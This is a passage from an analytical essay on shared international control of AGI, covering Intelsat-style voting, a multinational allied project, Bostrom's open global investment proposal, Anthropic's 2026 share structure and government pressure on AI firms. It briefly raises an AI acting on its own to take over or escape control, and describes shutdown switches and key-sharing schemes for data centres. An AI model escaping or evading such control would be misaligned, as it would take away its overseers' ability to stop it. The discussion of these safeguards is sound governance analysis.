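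The programme also shows how hard it is to discipline a company once governments depend on it. In 2024 Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft, all late, by an average of 238 days. The Pentagon had paid its contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage punctuality, under rules that let them collect part of the money for aircraft up to 60 days late. The aircraft could fly at least one of their missions 67% of the time in the 2021 fiscal year but 44% of the time in 2025, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026).

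Turkey's experience in the F-35 programme is a warning for junior partners. Turkey made 1,005 of the aircraft's parts, but the White House removed it from the programme in July 2019 for buying Russian radar systems. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) reports that the Americans found other suppliers at a cost of about $1.4 billion. That is roughly 0.3% of the total cost of acquiring the aircraft, so supplying parts gave Turkey very little power. The Netherlands would be in a much stronger position, because nobody else can make ASML's most advanced machines.

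### Votes for the allies

MacAskill would give allies formal votes, on the model of Intelsat, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its voting rules. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell after 60 days to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

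COMSAT, a private American company, managed the Intelsat system at first, and the US president appointed three of COMSAT's fifteen directors. Intelsat covered every continent by 1969. In 1973 a new agreement capped the American vote at 40%.

In MacAskill's design, the United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes. Eight other founders would share 15%: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 10% would go to all countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AGI, what values it has and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

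The rule about founders is the stronger protection. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to a major decision, so any four allies could block it. The rule about votes could give allies no protection, because companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and those votes disappeared, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote, and would pass the two-thirds mark by itself.

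MacAskill also tries to stop the United States from taking over. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds would have to consent to decrypt them. This is a digital version of the dual-key system for Britain's Thor missiles, but it is weaker because a model normally has to be decrypted to run, which gives whoever controls the building a chance to copy it. The switches also create a danger, because one hostile or careless government might be able to shut down systems that everyone relies on.

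Companies would have less power here than in Belfield's partnership. They could build the models under contract and own shares, but they couldn't vote. Members would also ban frontier training outside the project unless the project permitted it. Governments would share control, and companies would be in roughly the position DuPont had in the Manhattan Project.

Intelsat's history may make such a project look easier than it would be. Armed forces had their own satellites, so the members never had to share their most sensitive uses. The United States also gave up votes in 1973 to allies whose Cold War support it wanted. MacAskill's treaty would call for permanent terms within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. By then, an American government with AGI might not need anyone's support. Forethought points out that the United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites,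 but that dependence could end if AGI helped it make its own chips.

### A partnership without the superpowers

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership without the United States in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published by Oxford's AI governance initiative. They argue that countries without frontier models must either depend on American or Chinese systems, which their owners can withdraw, or use less AI and fall behind. A group of "bridge powers", including European countries, could avoid both outcomes by pooling chips, researchers and data.

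The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The memo projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the cluster for it $20.6 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. But a developer needs many experiments and several large runs, and the memo notes that others expect far higher costs. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, puts the cost of a frontier project by allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years, according to a podcast summary by Tom Reed. That is about $125 billion a year, roughly six times the projected price of the 2028 cluster.

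Staffing the partnership may also be harder than it sounds. According to the memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who moved to California decades ago and may not want to move back.

Abecassis and colleagues don't think the partnership has to match American spending. It could instead focus on new methods and on reliable systems for hospitals, governments and other cautious customers. That is sensible, but the partnership would still need American chips, so the US government could stop the project by blocking their sale.

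| | Belfield | Forethought | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| American role | Makes the main decisions | 52% of votes | None, apart from selling chips |
| Allies' power | To object or leave | Any four can block major decisions | They run the project |
| Companies' role | Partners who share costs and profits | Contractors and shareholders without votes | They build products on the shared models |
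| Other frontier training | Continues at first, then runs short of chips | Members ban it unless the project approves | Continues |

The blueprint would reduce American dominance the most, but it would add a competitor to the race, while the proposals by Belfield and MacAskill would remove several. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. The new team might also take more risks because it would start from behind, although its members hope to compete on safety.

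### Feasibility since 2024

Belfield put the allied partnership last on feasibility, and it now looks even less likely. Part of the argument for it was that training would become too expensive for companies, but five American technology companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The European Union opened a tender in July for up to seven large AI computing centres. It hopes for about €30 billion (about $35 billion) of public and private money, which is about 5% of what the five companies may spend in 2026. Companies that can pay for their own clusters have little reason to accept a government partnership for the money.

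Trust has also fallen. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, notes that the June order against Anthropic came less than two weeks after the company announced it was extending Mythos access to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The order made a partnership more attractive to the allies, but it also made them less likely to believe a promise of access. It showed that Washington can control who uses the models without giving any ally a vote.

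The allies are cooperating more with Washington, but not on joint training. Pax Silica, an American-led group with 24 signatories, deals mainly with supply chains for chips, minerals and computing power. The EU joined on June 25, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries also signed a related statement favouring growth over strict AI regulation.

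Efforts without the United States are still small. Canada and Germany agreed in February to cooperate more closely on AI (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Two months later, the Canadian developer Cohere made a deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Goldman treats the deal as part of a wider search for alternatives to American and Chinese AI (*Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, 2026).

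Experts disagree about whether these countries should try to build frontier models. In *The Race Worth Winning*, published in February, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued that these countries should compete on using AI well in their governments and economies. But in *The Moonshot*, Leicht writes that evidence keeps growing for the worst case, in which frontier models really are so important and America so unreliable.

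If open models stay only a few months behind the best closed ones, most countries can use them cheaply and have little need for a partnership. If the gap grows, allies will need one much more, but Winter-Levy expects Washington to have both the motive and the power to restrict access in that case. The United States would then be less willing to share control.

Allies would then need something to bargain with. MacAskill suggests that a few democracies form a coalition first and negotiate with the United States together, perhaps threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment. A joint project like the Oxford one could strengthen their position even if it never reached the frontier. Brookings warns against threatening to cut off supplies, since the allies need American chips and cloud services just as much.

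Washington may also try to stop such a coalition from forming. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling countries that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The letter was mainly a response to a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but it doesn't mention China, and its wording is broad enough to cover an independent project by America's allies. Reuters couldn't establish whether officials would send it.

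## Private companies open to investors worldwide under government rules

An allied project would take years to negotiate. Under Nick Bostrom's 2025 "open global investment" proposal, foreigners could gain a stake in AGI much sooner by buying shares in the companies building it. Those companies would stay private, and their host government would set safety rules for them and promise not to take them over. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", and it is the form of shared control closest to private control. He offers the idea tentatively, mainly so that people will compare it with a national project and with projects modelled on CERN or Intelsat.

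### AGI Corp

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary American company called AGI Corp. Anyone in the world could buy its shares, including rival governments, though perhaps no one country could hold more than around 20%. Charities, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds could invest on behalf of people too poor to buy shares themselves.

Some shares would carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares have one vote, a second class has ten and a third has 1,000. The company might sell ordinary shares to everyone but reserve the others for citizens of countries that agree to rules on responsible AI. If one share in every hundred carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one each, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes.

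AGI Corp's board would meet more often than most boards and have better means of internal oversight. The company could register as a public benefit corporation, whose directors are freer to put a stated mission ahead of profit. The US government could block a product, halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards, and vet technical staff to keep out spies.

In return, American leaders would promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Ideally, laws and treaties would back these promises. The company could also protect itself by keeping some data centres and intellectual property abroad, much as oil and mining companies do when they work in countries with unstable governments.

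### One company or several

The proposal has two versions, and Bostrom doesn't choose between them. In the first, there are several companies, and the industry looks much like today's but with more shareholders and firmer promises. In the second, the government would help a single company, AGI Corp, get far ahead of its competitors. It could subsidise AGI Corp, limit competitors' access to chips, let AGI Corp buy them despite competition law, or refuse to license anyone else to do frontier training.

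The choice depends on what kind of technology AGI is. If it resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If a misaligned superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, the leading developer needs to be able to slow down without a less careful rival overtaking it. Bostrom also notes that a company with competitors has less power to keep a harmful product off the market, because another company may sell it. The Pentagon's search for replacements for Claude is an example.

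In the single-company version, AGI Corp's monopoly would depend on a government licence, so the company would find it hard to refuse the government anything. It would have most of the dangers of a centralised project even though private investors would own it.

### A fairness calculation

Bostrom disputes the common assumption that a government project would be fairer than a private one, using a calculation based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. The coefficient comes from a curve showing what share of the total is held by the 10% of people in the world with the smallest stakes, then by the 20% with the smallest stakes, and so on. If *B* is the area under that curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2*B*. It is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one person holds everything.

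If the United States nationalized AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the Gini coefficient for worldwide ownership would be about 0.96. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so the Lorenz curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it would be 0.042 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.021, and the coefficient is 1 minus twice that area.

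Bostrom estimates inequality in worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. Nobody has measured this directly, so he starts from a figure of 0.889 for all wealth and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated than other property. On these numbers, open investment is somewhat less unequal than an American national project. Taxes should increase this difference, since governments around the world would tax the profits and spend some of the money on people who own no shares.

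The calculation is right, but its result depends heavily on population. If a country gives all its citizens equal stakes and foreigners nothing, the coefficient is 1 minus the country's share of the world's population. China's share is about 17%, so a Chinese state project that did this would score 0.83, much better than the roughly 0.91 for open investment, though few people outside China would find that reassuring. Equal stakes for the citizens of the nine founding countries in William MacAskill's Intelsat-based design would score about the same as open investment.

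Bostrom would reply that equal stakes are an optimistic assumption for any government project, and the Manhattan Project supports this view. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. But Bostrom's side of the comparison also relies on an optimistic assumption, that shareholders have influence in proportion to their shares.

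### Shares and votes

In November 2026 Anthropic first sold shares to the public, at $83 each. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company expected to net about $117 billion from this sale and a concurrent private one. The public sale brought the industry closer to Bostrom's ideal, because most people could previously own part of Anthropic only indirectly, for example through shares in Amazon or Google.

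Public investors in Anthropic got very little control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of shares, only one of which outsiders could buy. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes and no right to profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which elects a majority of the directors. According to Anthropic's filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. But if most of the founders fail to agree, the founders' share follows the split in the public's votes, so those votes can decide the matter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

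Bostrom's measure can be applied to these votes as well as money. If people around the world hold the other 49.9% of the votes as unequally as they hold shares in general, the coefficient for votes at the low end of his range is 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.90), or 0.95. At the high end, it is 0.96.

| Who holds the stakes or votes | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| All Americans equally | 0.96 |
| Seven founders with 50.1% of votes, investors worldwide with the rest | 0.95–0.96 |
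| Citizens of MacAskill's nine founding countries equally | 0.91 |
| The world's present shareholders | 0.90–0.92 |
| All Chinese citizens equally | 0.83 |

Votes at Anthropic are distributed about as unequally as in the nationalized project that Bostrom criticises. This comparison understates the company's inequality, because a bloc with 50.1% of the votes always defeats the other 49.9%, even when they are united.

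Bostrom suggests special share classes as a way for founders to preserve a company's mission when new investors arrive. There is a good argument for them, since investors who bought Anthropic shares for growth might vote to cut safety work, and founders with special shares could block them. But these shares also concentrate power in the founders' hands, so wide ownership does not by itself bring wide control.

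An investor that is also a supplier can put pressure on a developer without casting a vote. Zinner reports that Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares, also supplies it with computing equipment and offers to finance some of the cost.

### Rivals as shareholders

Bostrom hopes that a country with shares in a foreign AGI company would race less, because it would gain something even if it lost. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would lower the enmity *e*, the amount a team loses when a rival wins. Suppose the United States and China each have one project and *e* = 1. In the simplest version of the model, with *μ* = 1, the risk of disaster is 50%. If each country owned 20% of the other's project and cared only about profit, the winner would keep 80% of the gains and the loser would get 20%, a quarter as much. That would lower *e* to 0.75 and the risk to about 33%.

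But countries also care about military power, which shareholders don't receive. If profit and military power each make up half of what a country gains by winning, the same shareholdings lower *e* only to about 0.89 and the risk to 44%. Bostrom accepts that China would probably continue its own projects, though he thinks shares might slightly reduce their urgency or scale. The effect might be larger if everyone could see that racing was extremely dangerous, or if Chinese leaders had invested their own money.

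The American and Chinese governments would both have to allow the investment. American officials can block a foreign purchase, cap it or remove its voting rights on security grounds, and Bostrom admits that investors from unfriendly countries might need special waivers. China limits how much money its citizens can move abroad, and it forced Meta to give up its purchase of Manus. In a crisis, each country could freeze the other's shares, as the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. The shares would therefore be least secure when relations were worst, which is also when the two countries would most need a reason not to race.

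Shared ownership may do more to ease the race between American companies. Bostrom points out that investors can protect themselves by buying shares in every likely winner. Someone with equal stakes in all the leading developers has no financial reason to care which one comes first, and would lose money from an accident at any of them. Such investors might prefer a slower race if they controlled the companies, but they don't control Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI do more of the work of improving AI, and a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

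### Too little for the public, too much for the founders

*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) sorts the objections to Bostrom's proposal into three kinds: that it won't work, that it won't do enough, and that it will have bad side effects.

Several readers thought the proposal wouldn't do enough. One asked what it would do if a company, or an AI acting on its own, tried to take over the world. Bostrom answered that both the company and the government could refuse to go ahead with a dangerous system, and that every proposal for governing AGI faces the problem of an AI that escapes control. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, replied that a halt would address that problem directly. Bostrom agreed that anyone who wants to stop AGI altogether should choose a different proposal, but he thinks people are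 more likely to align AI than to shut it down.

That is a fair defence of a proposal about how to build AGI, but wide shareholding could make a later halt harder. If researchers found that nobody knew how to make the next generation safe, a long pause would wipe out much of the companies' value, and millions of voters and pension funds would share the loss. Another reader feared that a temporary arrangement would become permanent, because the most valuable company in history could defend its own structure. Bostrom intends the proposal only for the period before full superintelligence. He hopes people will be able to design something better by then, but doesn't explain how they would get a powerful company to accept it.

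The best-known complaint about side-effects came from Wei Dai, a computer scientist who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. Dai thinks the founders and early investors of AGI companies have made a catastrophe more likely, and objects to a plan that would legitimise their fortunes. Bostrom replied that society doesn't normally tie financial rewards to a person's effect on such risks, and that people who followed the existing rules should not lose their property afterwards. Governments could still raise taxes, for instance by adding ten percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion or 1% of GDP.

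The reply about property is reasonable, but the suggested tax would exempt almost everyone Dai has in mind. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, which is far less than 1% of American GDP (about $300 billion). The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which partly addresses the complaint about wealth. But they could give away even more and keep their share of the controlling vote.

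### Money is safer than independence

The objection that the proposal won't work is mostly about distrust of the United States. One reader argued that no foreign government could rely on any guarantee from the United States under Trump. Bostrom called this an overstatement because foreigners still buy American assets and yields on 30-year government bonds are not very high by historical standards. Investors may doubt many American commitments but still trust American property law, which is what his proposal relies on.

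There is a good case that property rights are more reliable than international agreements. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 to continue their atomic cooperation after the war, but Congress cut Britain off two years later. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides even a treaty that the Senate has approved. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fairly for private property it takes, and foreign owners can sue.

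But the Fifth Amendment mainly protects the owners' money, as one of Bostrom's own examples shows. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, and the US government seized them in 1877 after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million. They have refused it ever since because they want the land.

The same could happen to an AI company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, notes that the Constitution doesn't limit what the government can seize, as long as it pays, and suggests that it might gain control of Anthropic for much less than the company's target value of $1.4 trillion. It could do this by taking the founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes but no right to profits, so a court might struggle to put a high price on it. Congress would still have to authorise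 the seizure, and the founders would argue that control of the company is very valuable. If they lost, the company could no longer refuse the government, even though ordinary investors could keep all their shares.

Open global investment depends on property law both to reassure investors and to preserve the company's half of the dual veto, but property law is much better at reassuring investors than at preserving the veto.

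### Stopping a company without taking it

The government also needs the power to stop a dangerous release, which is hard to separate from the power to control a company. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. Two days of a complete sales ban would therefore cost it more than it could ever have earned from its disputed Pentagon agreement. Courts seldom require compensation for losses caused by a safety rule, so an official who can impose such a ban can demand a great deal in return for lifting it, without taking any property.

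Several of Bostrom's protections against seizure also make a dangerous company harder to stop. If AGI Corp keeps copies of its weights in other countries, the United States can't easily seize them all or shut them all down, and thieves have more places to attack. Bostrom also wants politicians and other powerful people to own shares so that they would oppose confiscation, but they would have the same reason to oppose an expensive safety rule.

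One of his technical ideas handles the problem better. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and send regular signed messages to the company's American data centres, which would stop working if too few messages arrived. No country could shut them down alone, but two-thirds of the key-holders could do so together if the United States seized the company. This could make the company useless to the government that seized it, but it couldn't force the release of a model that government had banned, because the keys can only switch computers off. The scheme's weak point is that officials who controlled the buildings might be able to remove the switches.

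Bostrom expects that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly, and compares this to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their own judgement. He suggests regular meetings between the company and senior officials, government representatives inside the company, or a full public-private partnership. Each of these would help the government react in time, but would also make the two sides less independent of each other and give officials more ways to direct a company they had promised to leave alone.

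Congress could reduce the conflict by passing a law like the one Conner wants, which would put time limits on restrictions and let courts review them. The law could also forbid officials from asking for shares, contracts or favours in exchange for approval. No such law existed in 2026, when officials tested most of the promises that Bostrom's proposal depends on.

### Promises after 2026

| What the government would promise | What happened in 2026 | Effect on trust |
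|---|---|---|
| Not to commandeer a company | Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits, then dropped the threat | Weaker |
| To restrict companies only under clear safety rules | The June order against Anthropic gave no details of the security concern | Much weaker |
| To let foreigners share in the technology | The same order covered every foreign national | Much weaker |
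| Not to take shares | Trump welcomed talks about a stake in OpenAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking 50% of AI companies | Somewhat weaker |
| To pay for any property it takes | It seized no AI company | Little change |

The Sanders proposal had not become law. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) attacks it as a recipe for disaster. A government that took half of a company worth $1.4 trillion without paying would be taking $700 billion, which would break the central promise of open global investment. A gift of 5% would not break that promise, provided it was truly voluntary.

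The courts gave Anthropic some protection against the Pentagon. Foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in June won no similar protection, and owning shares would not have restored their access.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company's filing warned investors of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. Investors bought the shares anyway, and the price closed at $88.91 on November 20, about 7% above the offer. This supports Bostrom's claim that people still trust American property law. It is much weaker evidence that the company can refuse its government, because a developer that agreed to every official request could also be an excellent investment.
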